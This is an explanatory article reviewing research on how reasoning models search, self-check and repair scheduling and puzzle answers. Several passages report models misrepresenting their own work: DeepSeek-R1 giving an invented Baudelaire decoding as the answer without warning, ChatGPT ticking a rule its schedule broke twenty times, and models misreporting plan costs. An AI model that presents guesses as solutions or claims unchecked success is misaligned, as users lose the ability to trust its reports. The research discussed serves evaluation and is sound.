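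The researchers then read 50 replies each from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 to cryptograms, which are quotations with every letter replaced by another. Fifteen of QwQ's replies were cut off at its limit of 32,000 tokens, and another 26 stopped early with only part of the answer. DeepSeek-R1 stopped at its most likely guess in 39 of its 50 replies.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limited supply of tokens, but that can't be the whole explanation for DeepSeek-R1. Its cryptogram replies averaged about 10,300 tokens, while its replies to easy 9×9 Sudokus averaged about 14,500, so it usually had tokens left when it stopped. Cryptograms also offer few firm clues, which makes guessing more likely than it would be for a rota with explicit rules.

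### When the first attempt isn't enough

Another way to study search is to compare puzzles that need it with puzzles that mostly don't. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring*, using the colouring problem behind exam timetables. Their puzzles have four to eight dots (the exams) and two to four colours (the time slots).

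To measure how much search a puzzle needs, Heyman and Zylberberg wrote a program that never undoes a choice. It gives each dot the first colour that none of its neighbours has, and fails if there isn't one. This method can fail even when a schedule exists. Suppose exam A clashes with B, B with C, and C with D, and there are two slots. Putting A and D in the same slot breaks no rule, but B then has to take the other slot and C has none left. They ran the program 10,000 times on each solvable puzzle, taking the dots in random order, and recorded how often it succeeded.

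| Eight dots, four colours | o1-mini, errors | DeepSeek-R1, errors |
|---|---|---|
| Program succeeds in 50% to 90% of runs | about 4.5% | about 3% |
| Program succeeds in under 50% of runs | about 16% | about 10.5% |

Both reasoning models made more than three times as many errors on puzzles where a single pass usually fails as on the other group. The four older models without long reasoning were wrong more than 60% of the time in both groups. Heyman and Zylberberg conclude that reasoning models had improved more at working step by step than at exploring alternatives. They infer this from error rates, but puzzles that defeat the simple program may also be harder in other ways. DeepSeek-R1 still solved nearly nine out of ten of those puzzles. Neither reasoning model was perfect even on puzzles with four dots and two colours, where DeepSeek-R1 failed in 2 of 315 attempts when the puzzle was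 worded mathematically.

A model can also abandon a promising line of reasoning too soon, which is called "underthinking." On day three of the nine-person puzzle, this would mean dropping the group 159 as soon as putting 2 with 4 fails, without trying 2 with 6. The mistake would be harmless there because 168, the other possible group for person 1, also leads to a valid day. In a more constrained puzzle, it could make the model miss the only solution.

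*Retro-Search* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from Wang and colleagues, who found that wrong answers often come with long working that keeps switching between ideas. Lu and colleagues looked for such switches in working that had reached the right answer. They cut this working into lines of thought at words like "wait" and "alternatively". At each cut, they had a model continue the previous line of thought, with those words blocked for the next step. If the continuation reached the right answer in fewer steps, it replaced the original.

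Lu and colleagues then trained models on the shortened working and compared them with models trained on the unshortened version. In the ten comparisons they tabulate, the first group wrote less every time and scored higher in seven, so some of the switching was unnecessary. But the test used mathematics questions. It also doesn't show that more persistence would have made failed attempts succeed, because Lu and colleagues revised only successful ones.

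A program that backtracks avoids both looping and underthinking because it leaves a line of search only when that line has failed, and then doesn't return to it. A model that backtracks in prose has to judge from its own text whether a line has failed.

### The first solution found

Many scheduling puzzles have more than one valid answer, and a search can stop at any of them. Hou and Tang used puzzles with exactly two, four or six solutions and asked each model for an answer 32 times. They tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. On the six-solution puzzles, the most frequent solution made up 58% to 72% of a model's valid answers. If the models had been equally likely to give each solution, it would have made up about 26%.

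A simple search rule often predicted the favourite answer. The search starts with the item that has the fewest possible values, as a ward manager might start with the nurse who has the fewest free days. It tries values in the order the puzzle lists them, backs up when none fits, and stops at the first complete solution. Hou and Tang compared this rule with one that takes items in the order of their names. They wrote new puzzles and recorded both predictions before running the models. Where the predictions differed, 42% to 48% of the answers from the three main models matched the fewest-values rule, and 11% to 16% matched name order.

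The rule describes the answers, but the models may compute them in some other way. It also leaves many answers unexplained. In these puzzles, the item with the fewest possible values is always the one that the most clues mention, so the experiment can't show which of the two properties affects the model.

When Hou and Tang reversed the order of the values throughout the puzzle, the share of answers matching the solution the rule predicts rose by 42 to 49 percentage points. They then tested separately the order in which the puzzle introduces the values and the order of the clues about each item. The clue order shifted the answers by only 4 to 7 points.

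Stopping at the first valid rota is reasonable for someone who needs any valid rota, but too early for someone who wants the shortest schedule, because the first solution may not be the shortest. It also doesn't suit a user who asks several times hoping to see different options. The models could produce the rarer solutions, and did so 95% to 100% of the time on average when extra facts ruled out the others. Telling the models to choose at random hardly changed the range of answers, but shuffling the labels and the facts widened it much more. On the six-solution puzzles, shuffling raised the number of solutions Qwen3-1.7B used from the equivalent of 2.5 to 4.6, while its validity rate stayed close to 97%.

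The models usually finish the search on puzzles as small as these, but that doesn't show what happens when a model has to place hundreds of shifts.

### Do models try less on the hardest puzzles?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a June 2025 paper from Apple, started a public argument about what happens as puzzles grow. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be enlarged step by step, and the argument centred on two of them. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In the river crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

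Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which differed from model to model. The models at first wrote out more reasoning as the puzzles grew. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although they were mostly well below their token limits. This decrease in reasoning was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

One objection was that the largest puzzles required more text than the models could write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates ten tokens per move, corrected from five in an earlier version. At that rate, the move list for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The list for 13 disks takes about 82,000, so neither model could have passed that test, however well it reasoned.

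The comment also considers a stricter case, in which the model writes out the whole list again at every step. For M moves this takes

10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1) tokens

Even a seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves, would then need about 81,000 tokens, and the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Apple's prompt partly supports this reading, since it instructed the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution. But if the models had worked this way, they would have reached the token limit, and mostly they didn't come near it.

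In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers with more than 12 disks and added evidence against the objection. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40, long before they ran out of space.

Small errors adding up over many moves don't fully explain this either. If a model made errors at a constant rate, a first error at around move 40 would imply a rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, it would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right on five disks, so it made more errors per move in the larger puzzles.

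The objection about the river crossing is more serious. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so a model that failed on those puzzles was wrong only in not saying they were impossible. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and explains that larger ones need a boat that holds four. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models already failed at three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in only 11 crossings.

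*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, reports success on river crossings with more than 100 pairs. These puzzles must have used a boat that holds at least four people, which makes search unnecessary. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the pattern repeats until everyone is across. Actors always stay with their own agents. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much search a puzzle requires, just as the number of tasks was in the single-mode projects.

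The Tower of Hanoi doesn't test search very well either, because it has a standard algorithm. Apple's researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. That suggests the models have trouble keeping track of a long series of steps.

After these corrections, the results for the largest towers and the impossible crossings no longer count against the models. But reasoning models from early 2025 did fail on some short puzzles that have solutions, and they wrote less as puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed. The replication also found that the amount of working varied with difficulty, and that models wrote much less when a task seemed too hard for them. Neither paper establishes why. A model may have learned to give up early on tasks it is unlikely to solve, which would be sensible for a list of a thousand moves but harmful for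 a rota that needed one more attempt. The experiments also don't show whether models from 2026 behave the same way.

### Four ways to stop

The simplest way for a search to fail is for the model to run out of tokens. The user then gets an empty or cut-off reply, which is frustrating but can't be mistaken for a solution. Tso and colleagues allowed their models 64,000 tokens per reply. Of 1,200 attempts, 22 ended without a usable answer, and in 18 of those the model used all 64,000 on reasoning and never wrote a schedule. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, accounts for 13 of the 22, and Tso and colleagues think its long reasoning is the likely cause. This is the opposite of the shrinking effort that Shojaee and colleagues describe.

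A model can also give an answer that is openly incomplete. In the cryptogram that Chen and colleagues print, QwQ-32B wrote that it would stop there while several words of its answer were still in code. The partial tournament schedule that erobz got from ChatGPT in May 2025 is another example. Some models rarely stop openly. In the colouring test, Llama 3.1 declined to give a definite answer in about 1.5% of its replies to one set of puzzles, and the other five models never did.

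In other replies, the model gives a complete answer but labels it as a guess, so the user at least knows to check it. QwQ's reply to the logic puzzle with the two dates ended this way, with a remark that the answer was the best possible given the complexity.

The most misleading ending is a guess that the model presents as the answer. Chen and colleagues print an example from DeepSeek-R1, which was given a coded quotation from the poet Charles Baudelaire to decode. In its working, which is separate from the reply, the model switched to making up an answer "based on common Baudelaire themes". The reply then gave a sentence about beauty and truth, without warning that it was a guess. The coded quotation has 17 words and the model's sentence has eight, so the answer can't be right. Readers could catch the error by counting the words, but few would, because the sentence sounds like Baudelaire.

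This is a single example. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of DeepSeek-R1's 39 guesses came without a warning in the reply.

The evidence on newer models is uneven. Tso and colleagues show that some models still ran out of tokens in early 2026. The counts of partial answers and guesses come from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both now well over a year old. The 2026 scheduling benchmarks can't update those counts because they require a schedule in a fixed format. Of the 1,200 attempts in Tso and colleagues' tests, 553 failed, and 531 of those ended with an answer that broke at least one rule. Some of these answers may have been honest mistakes and others guesses after an abandoned search, but the format provided no way to indicate which.

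## Why a model says that every constraint is met

In an ordinary conversation, where no fixed format prevents it, a chatbot often comments on its own schedule. In the darts league, ChatGPT marked a rule as met, although its table broke that rule twenty times. A proper check would have found a repeat within the first two weeks of fixtures.

### The four steps of a self-check

To check one constraint, a model has to recall it, find the schedule entries it concerns, compare them with it, and record the result. Each step can fail on a version of the first section's nine-person schedule in which 8 and 9 are swapped on the last day. The four days are then 123 456 789, 147 258 369, 159 267 348 and 169 248 357.

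| Step | What a correct check does | How it can fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Takes up the rule that every pair meets exactly once | Tests an easier rule, that everyone appears once a day |
| Find | Looks up 1 and 9 on all four days | Stops at day 3, where it finds them together in 159 |
| Compare | Counts two meetings where the rule allows one | Counts person 1's meetings, gets eight, and expects eight |
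| Record | Marks the rule as broken | Writes a tick anyway |

The failures in the first three rows are hard to notice because in each one the model applies the wrong test, and the schedule passes it. Everyone does appear once a day, people 1 and 9 do meet, and person 1 does have eight meetings.

A model can also miss the fault without making a mistake, if it checks only part of the schedule. Persons 3, 5 and 7 each meet all eight others exactly once, so a model that checks only one of them finds nothing wrong. If it checks three of the 36 pairs at random, it misses all eight faulty pairs about 46% of the time. A model that then said "the pairings check out" would be honestly reporting what it found, but it would have checked too little of the schedule.

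### Ticks without a comparison

A written tally of the nine-person schedule lists 36 pairs. A tick to mark a constraint as met takes one or two tokens, and the model can write the tick without writing the tally first.

Language models continue a text with whatever is likely to come next. A tick is much more likely than a cross after a finished schedule, a heading such as "Verification" and the name of a rule, because people usually correct any faults they find before they show anyone the schedule. A model can therefore produce a convincing row of ticks without checking the schedule against the rules. Training may also have rewarded confident endings.

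A model may have checked a constraint even if it shows only a tick beside it. A reasoning model may have done the tally in its hidden reasoning, and some comparison can happen inside the computation that produces the tick. But if the model would have written the same ticks for a faulty schedule, they are no evidence that this one is correct.

A model can recall a rule without comparing its answer to it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives an example from a writing task that forbids the model to use a certain letter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed the task 288 times, and in 52 of those failures it used the forbidden letter while restating the rule. Claude 4.7 Opus did so in 46 of its 146 failures. These rates don't apply to schedules, because letters are an awkward test for programs that read text in word fragments, and GPT-5.5 never failed in this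 way.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) measured how well GPT-4 checks answers. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doesn't write long hidden reasoning, so the figures are out of date. The study is still useful because it separates two errors that a single accuracy figure would combine: accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one.

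They chose four kinds of problem whose answers a simple program can check. In the Game of 24, the solver uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Graph colouring is the exam timetable problem, here with small graphs. Blocksworld asks for a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic but replaces the familiar words, so an action might be called "succumb" and require a condition called "pain".

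To measure the two error rates, Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 proposed answers that they already knew to be right or wrong. For each graph they prepared a correct colouring, one with a single error, one with too many colours, a random one, and one that GPT-4 had written. The prompt listed the connections and the colours. GPT-4 had to reply only "Verifier confirmed success" if the colouring was right, and otherwise point out which connected dots shared a colour.

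They also had GPT-4 work on 100 problems of each kind in a loop. It proposed an answer, then checked it in a separate request. If it accepted the answer, the loop ended. Otherwise, its criticism went into the next request for a solution, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they ran the loop with an outside checker whose only feedback to GPT-4 was that an answer was wrong.

| Problem | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved at first attempt | Solved with self-criticism | Solved with outside checker |
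|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

Self-criticism helped in Blocksworld and did harm in the other three. In graph colouring, GPT-4 solved 16 of the 100 problems at the first attempt, but it then rejected nearly all of its correct answers and went on to worse ones. (The published Blocksworld figures don't add up. The two error rates amount to 88 mistakes in 500 checks, while the stated accuracy of 71.8% implies 141.)

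These results are almost the reverse of what happened with the darts league. GPT-4 accepted few wrong colourings because it accepted hardly any colourings at all. It made a false statement about 98 of the 100 correct colourings, most often that two dots of the same colour were connected when they were not. A timetable checker that made this mistake would find two exams in one slot and wrongly report that a student sits both. This failure to look up the right entries produces false alarms rather than false reports of success.

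Long lists of constraints make valid schedules rarer and make a model more likely to reject a valid schedule by mistake. If the model wrongly reports a violation of even one of several hundred constraints, it rejects the whole schedule.

The wording of the request probably matters too. Stechly and colleagues asked for the check separately and told GPT-4 what to do if it found a fault. In the darts conversation, ChatGPT added the check itself, at the end of an answer it had already presented as correct. The same model might look for faults in the first situation and tick every constraint in the second, so the low rate of wrongly accepted colourings is weak evidence of how often chatbots falsely report success in conversation.

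In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes got one of the last two steps right and the other wrong. When it had to calculate the value of a correct expression and then judge it, it got 24 for 81.6% of the expressions but marked only 79.1% as correct, so it misjudged some after calculating the right value. When one operation in the expression was wrong, GPT-4 calculated the right value for fewer than half of the expressions but correctly rejected 92.1%. A miscalculated result is usually not 24 either, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the model checked the expression correctly.

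Near misses were harder to reject than obvious errors. GPT-4 wrongly accepted 4.5% of random expressions and 17.1% of expressions with one wrong number. It correctly judged only 71% of the expressions it had written itself, the lowest rate of the five groups, although this group had just 100 expressions.

Stechly and colleagues also print a reply in which GPT-4 checked a colouring dot by dot, declared each assignment correct, and ended with "Verifier confirmed success". Early in the reply, GPT-4 wrote that dot 2 is connected to dot 12. Near the end, it wrote that the two aren't connected, and gave this as the reason dot 12 is correctly coloured. The dots have different colours, so the contradiction doesn't affect the verdict, but one of the statements must be false, and GPT-4 approved an assignment after each. Stechly and colleagues don't say whether the colouring was correct.

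### Writing the check out

Stechly and colleagues also told GPT-4 to think step by step before judging an answer. In the Game of 24, wrongly accepted answers fell from 10.4% to 0.2% and wrongly rejected ones from 20.7% to 4.3%. When GPT-4 criticized and revised its own answers this way, it solved 32% of the problems instead of 3%, close to the 38% it reached with an outside checker's explanations of its errors. Some of the gain may have come from listing the given numbers in the step-by-step prompt. The first prompt, as printed, refers to "only the given numbers" without listing them.

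The written check used 17 times as many output tokens and helped less on other tasks. In graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 60.2% of the correct answers and accepted more of the wrong ones than before, and the loop solved none of the problems. Checking an expression with four numbers takes three operations, while checking even the small example graph in the paper means looking up 17 connections, and one mistake is enough to make the verdict wrong.

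Reasoning models write such checks without being told to. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine what these checks achieve, although the studies test models on mathematics, arithmetic and riddles instead of schedules.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 transcripts of reasoning from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find every possible answer in each transcript. They defined a reflection as the stretch between one such answer and the next, and recorded whether it changed the answer. People who reviewed a sample judged 94% of the extractions correct.

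More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after a model's first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure sounds worse than it is because it includes correct answers that the model should have kept. Even a perfect checker would confirm most first answers if most of them were correct. The gain in accuracy is more informative. If a model's first answer were correct a hypothetical 70% of the time, even a gain of 3.5 points would mean that its later working fixed, on balance, only about one in nine of its wrong answers.

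Schedules may be easier to check than these problems, because a model can compare a schedule directly with its rules. A competition question asks for a number, and often the only way to check the number is to solve the question again, with the same chance of making the same mistake. Kang and colleagues also don't count corrections that a model makes before its first complete answer, and much of the repair work on a schedule would happen at that stage.

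Another possibility is that a model writes a check and then ignores it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested this by slightly changing the numbers in one step of a model's working and measuring how its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier working intact and once with the numbers in the earlier working changed too. The score of a step is the average size of the two changes:

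score = ½ × (|change with earlier working intact| + |change with earlier working altered|)

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, which means that it moved the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point on average. On a standard set of mathematics problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps written by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% of those written by Kimi-K2.6, a much larger open-weight model from 2026. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks.

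A check can be worth making even if it only confirms an answer that the working has already established, so a low score can be harmless. It is more worrying that, when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the earlier working, the model sometimes gave the wrong answer even though its self-check contained the correct calculation. In these cases, they adjusted the model's internal activity while it processed the check, so that it gave the check more weight. At best, this recovered the right answer about 51% of the time, so the model could use the correct check but didn't by default.

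*The Validation Gap* (2025) examines how four small models detect errors in arithmetic. An important part of the mechanism responds to whether the digits in a calculation match those in the final answer. This catches copying errors but not a wrong number that appears in both places. Blocking this part of the models made them considerably better at detecting such repeated errors. In scheduling, the equivalent would be to compare a summary with the table from which the model wrote it. The two can match even if the table breaks the rules.

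Reasoning models also sometimes discard right answers, as GPT-4 did. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) describes models that wrote the correct solution to a Japanese riddle in their working and then gave a different answer.

### Costs and profits that the models misreported

Tso and colleagues come closest to counting false reports on scheduling and similar planning tasks. They required models to return a plan together with its objective value, such as total cost, profit or finishing time. A checker independently recalculated the value from the plan, so the two values could be compared.

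| Model | Misreported values, of 200 tasks | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 13% | 105% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 22 | 14% | 129% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24 | 11% | 126% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 | 9% | 107% |
| o4-mini | 26 | 4% | 129% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 34 | 21% | about 10 million % |

The six models together misreported 150 of 1,200 values, or one in eight. Some errors concern only units. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's largest errors come from investment portfolios, where it gave returns as percentages instead of decimals. Other values are plainly wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro returned a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true objective value.

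A model can work out the cost of a finished plan without any search, by looking up the entries and adding them, which is the same kind of work as checking a constraint. These models could also reason at length before they answered. An error rate of one in eight therefore suggests that checks on constraints can go wrong too, but it doesn't show how often. A plan with a wrong total may still follow every rule, and a model that adds up costs badly may still detect that two shifts overlap. The values may also belong to an earlier version of the plan that the model revised before it replied. Tso and colleagues conclude that a system that decides automatically whether to accept or improve a plan shouldn't rely on the model's reported value.

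### What the benchmarks leave out

There seems to be no published count of false success reports on scheduling puzzles. The benchmarks check only the schedule, not what the model says about it. Sharma and Sharma remove any extra text from a reply before they mark it, which would include a claim that all constraints hold. Jain and Wetter sort invalid schedules by the type of rule they break. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, another scheduling study from August 2026, classifies schedules written directly by models as unreadable, invalid or valid.

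This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well models schedule. But GPT-5.5 returned an invalid schedule for nearly half of SCHEDBench, and so these results don't show how many of those schedules it would have said were valid.

A simple experiment could fill this gap. Researchers could ask a model for a schedule and a yes or no on whether it meets each constraint, then run an outside checker. They could count how many valid and invalid schedules the model claimed were valid, and how many it did not. They would need to run the experiment both with and without asking about each constraint, because the question may prompt a check that the model would otherwise skip.

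### Explanations that don't match the computation

A user who doubts the chatbot's claim that a rule is met can ask how it checked. The answer may explain a correct way to check the rule without accurately describing what the model did.

Researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59, and found that it follows two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is around 92, the other works out that the last digit must be 5, and together they give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, the model instead describes the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

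In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models. These models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating along the helix, much as a person adds hours on a clock face. They didn't study the models' explanations, but a model that adds this way and says it carried the 1 would also be describing a method it didn't use.

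The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to add by getting sums right, but learned separately to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. It may have no access to its own method when it writes the explanation. The same could apply to "I compared every pair across all four days", which is how a careful person would describe checking the golfers' schedule. The answer in the addition example was correct, so a false account of the method doesn't mean that the result is wrong. But because the account can be false, a convincing one is little reason to trust the result.

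*Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), a University of Colorado Boulder study, tested models on 6×6 Sudokus, which use the numbers 1 to 6. Four open-weight models solved almost none, while OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 59 of 100. The researchers then chose 20 puzzles with a wider spread of difficulty, of which o1-preview solved 13, and had two people rate each explanation.

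| Question | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation justify the solution? | 5% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Is it clear and detailed? | 7.5% | 32.5% | 60% |
| Does it teach a way of solving Sudokus? | 2.5% | 52.5% | 45% |

With 40 ratings per question, 5% is two ratings. Seven of the 20 solutions were wrong, and no honest explanation can justify a wrong grid. But those seven account for only 14 ratings, so most explanations of correct grids also failed to get a clear yes. The raters said that o1-preview often stated where a number went without giving a reason.

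The study is small, and all three raters were connected with the project. It also measures how good the explanations are for a reader, and doesn't compare them with the model's internal computation. A model could solve a puzzle by sound deduction and still explain it badly. But the ratings do show that o1-preview could produce a correct grid without an argument for it, so a reader still had to check the rows, columns and boxes to know whether the grid was right.

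### What a success statement is worth

How much a claim of success should raise a user's confidence depends on how often the model makes the same claim about invalid schedules. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. Suppose that 65% of a model's schedules are valid, which was GPT-5.2-pro's rate over all ten areas in the tests by Tso and colleagues. Suppose also that it claims success for 95% of its valid schedules and 80% of its invalid ones. The last two figures are invented, since nobody has measured them. In 400 schedules, the result would be:

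| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model claims success | 247 | 112 | 359 |
| Model makes no such claim | 13 | 28 | 41 |
| Total | 260 | 140 | 400 |

The claim is right in 247 of 359 cases. As a formula,

P(valid, given a claim) = (0.65 × 0.95) / (0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.80) ≈ 0.69

Reading the claim that every constraint is met should raise the user's estimate of the probability that the schedule is valid from 65% to 69%. A missing claim is more informative, because only 13 of the 41 schedules without one (32%) are valid, but the model rarely leaves it out.

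The calculation is shorter with odds, which here means the number of valid schedules for every invalid one:

odds after the claim = odds before it × (0.95 / 0.80)

The fraction in brackets is about 1.19. If the model claimed success equally often for valid and invalid schedules, the fraction would be 1 and a claim would be no evidence that the schedule was valid, however confident it sounded. If the model claimed success for only 10% of its invalid schedules, the fraction would be 9.5 and a claim would be right about 95% of the time.

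This fraction can vary widely for a single model, as it did when GPT-4 checked answers. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted 79.3% of right answers and 10.4% of wrong ones, so the fraction was 7.6. In graph colouring it accepted 4.2% of right answers and 6.5% of wrong ones, so the fraction was below 1 and "Verifier confirmed success" was, if anything, a slight sign of an error. The difference between those two colouring rates may be due to chance, since GPT-4 accepted only five of the 118 correct colourings. With the step-by-step prompt, the fraction for colouring rose to 3.7.

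How often the model solves the puzzle matters just as much. In Sharma and Sharma, GPT-5.5's schedules were valid for 98.1% of job-shop puzzles and 22.0% of single-mode projects. With the invented claim rates of 95% and 80%, the same statement that every constraint is met would be right 98% of the time for a job shop and 25% of the time for a project.

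## What happens after the user rejects the answer

A user who checks the schedule may find a broken constraint and point it out. The chatbot will often agree and return a new schedule, as ChatGPT did in the darts conversations. This exchange is a repair round. Its result can be hard to judge because the new schedule may look quite different even if the chatbot has fixed nothing.

### Four outcomes of a repair round

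The faulty nine-person schedule from earlier had the groups 123 456 789 on day 1, 147 258 369 on day 2, 159 267 348 on day 3, and 169 248 357 on day 4. Suppose the user points out that 1 and 9 meet on both day 3 and day 4. The chatbot could give any of these replies.

| Outcome | New schedule, day by day | Pairs that meet twice | Pairs that never meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real repair | 123 456 789, 147 258 369, 159 267 348, 168 249 357 | 0 | 0 |
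| Same schedule again | 123 456 789, 147 258 369, 159 267 348, 169 248 357 | 4 | 4 |
| Relabelled copy | 158 247 369, 148 269 357, 123 456 789, 167 259 348 | 4 | 4 |
| Local fix that breaks other pairs | 123 456 789, 147 258 369, 159 267 348, 167 248 359 | 6 | 6 |

An identical schedule is easy to spot by comparing the tables. The relabelled copy, which swaps 1 and 2 throughout the rejected schedule and shuffles the days, is harder to spot because only one of its four days appears in the rejected table, and that one has moved from day 1 to day 3. The copy no longer has the fault the user pointed out, that 1 and 9 meet twice, but it breaks the same rule because they now never meet.

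Swapping names throughout a schedule can't repair it if the rules treat everyone alike, because the number of faulty pairs stays the same. But in a hospital rota, where one nurse is on leave and another can't work nights, swapping names may fix some violations and cause others.

Sorting the numbers within each group, then the groups within each day, then the days themselves reveals a copy that only reorders the schedule, because the two versions become identical. Detecting a copy that renames people requires comparing something that doesn't depend on names, such as how many repeated meetings each person has. In the rejected schedule, 8 and 9 have two each, 1, 2, 4 and 6 have one each, and 3, 5 and 7 have none. The copy also has two people with two, four with one and three with none. A different distribution would rule out a copy, but a match only makes one likely. The proof is a renaming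 that turns one schedule into the other. Since a renaming must pair people who have the same number of repeated meetings, there are only 2 × 24 × 6 = 288 to try, instead of 362,880.

In the last row of the table, the model has separated 1 from 9 by swapping 9 and 7 on day 4. The swap puts four other pairs together for a second time (1 and 7, 6 and 7, 3 and 9, and 5 and 9). A user who checks only the pair they complained about will think the schedule is fixed, although it now has twelve faulty pairs instead of eight.

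Twelve swaps on day 4 would separate 1 and 9. Swapping 8 with 9 repairs the whole schedule, five others leave four pairs meeting twice, as before, and the remaining six make the schedule worse. Day 3 is also in the complaint, so the model might change that day instead, but no arrangement of day 3 can work because 6 and 9 already meet on both day 2 and day 4. Even though a single swap is enough here, a model that looks only at the named pair has little basis for choosing the right one.

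Repairs can also lead back to a schedule the user has already rejected. If the user now complains that 5 and 9 meet twice, the model may swap 9 and 7 back, which restores the first schedule. *CyberCorrect* (2026), a method for automatic self-correction, stops if an answer matches the one from two rounds earlier and returns the best answer so far. This check misses longer cycles, which a program could catch by comparing each new schedule with all the earlier ones.

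### GPT-4 and the colouring puzzles

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) provides the clearest comparison of different kinds of complaint on a puzzle close to scheduling. It tested GPT-4 on the colouring problem that underlies exam timetables. Stechly and Kambhampati also worked on the 2024 study of GPT-4 as a checker, and the success rates in both studies are dated.

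The researchers generated 100 random graphs with 10 to 17 dots and an average of 24 connections. Each prompt listed the connections in sentences and gave the number of colours allowed. GPT-4 had to reply with a colour for every dot and nothing else. If a checker rejected the colouring, GPT-4 received feedback along with the earlier conversation and tried again, up to 15 times.

| Condition | Feedback after a rejected colouring | Puzzles solved, of 100 |
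|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | none | 16 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | its own criticism | 1 |
| Outside checker, pass or fail | only that the colouring is wrong | about 40 |
| Outside checker, one error | one pair of connected dots with the same colour | about 40 |
| Outside checker, all errors | every such pair | about 40 |
| 15 separate attempts | none; the checker picks out a correct answer | 40 |

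The three kinds of feedback from the outside checker did not differ significantly in how much they helped. A complete list of errors helped about as much as a message saying only that the colouring was wrong.

When GPT-4 checked itself, it rejected its own correct colourings, as it did in the later study. It produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 conversations, but only its answer after the last round of criticism counted. If an outside checker had ended each conversation at the first correct colouring, GPT-4's unreliable criticism would have worked as well as accurate feedback.

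The last row of the table suggests that the feedback may not have contributed to the gain. GPT-4 might simply have had more chances to produce a correct colouring, while the checker kept any that passed. To test this, Stechly and colleagues drew 15 answers per puzzle without feedback, each in a separate conversation and with more randomness in the wording. The result was again 40, and five answers per puzzle came close to that.

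If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.16 and k = 15, this gives about 93%, far more than 40%. The puzzles must have differed a lot in difficulty, so that GPT-4 would solve some within a few attempts and others almost never. Repeated attempts help with the first group whether or not the model understands the complaint.

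GPT-4 did respond to the feedback, however. When the checker named one pair of dots that wrongly shared a colour, GPT-4 gave them different colours in its next attempt 94% of the time. When the checker listed all such pairs, GPT-4 fixed 84% of them. In most rounds, therefore, GPT-4 fixed the named pair but the colouring was still wrong somewhere else, as in the last row of the nine-person table.

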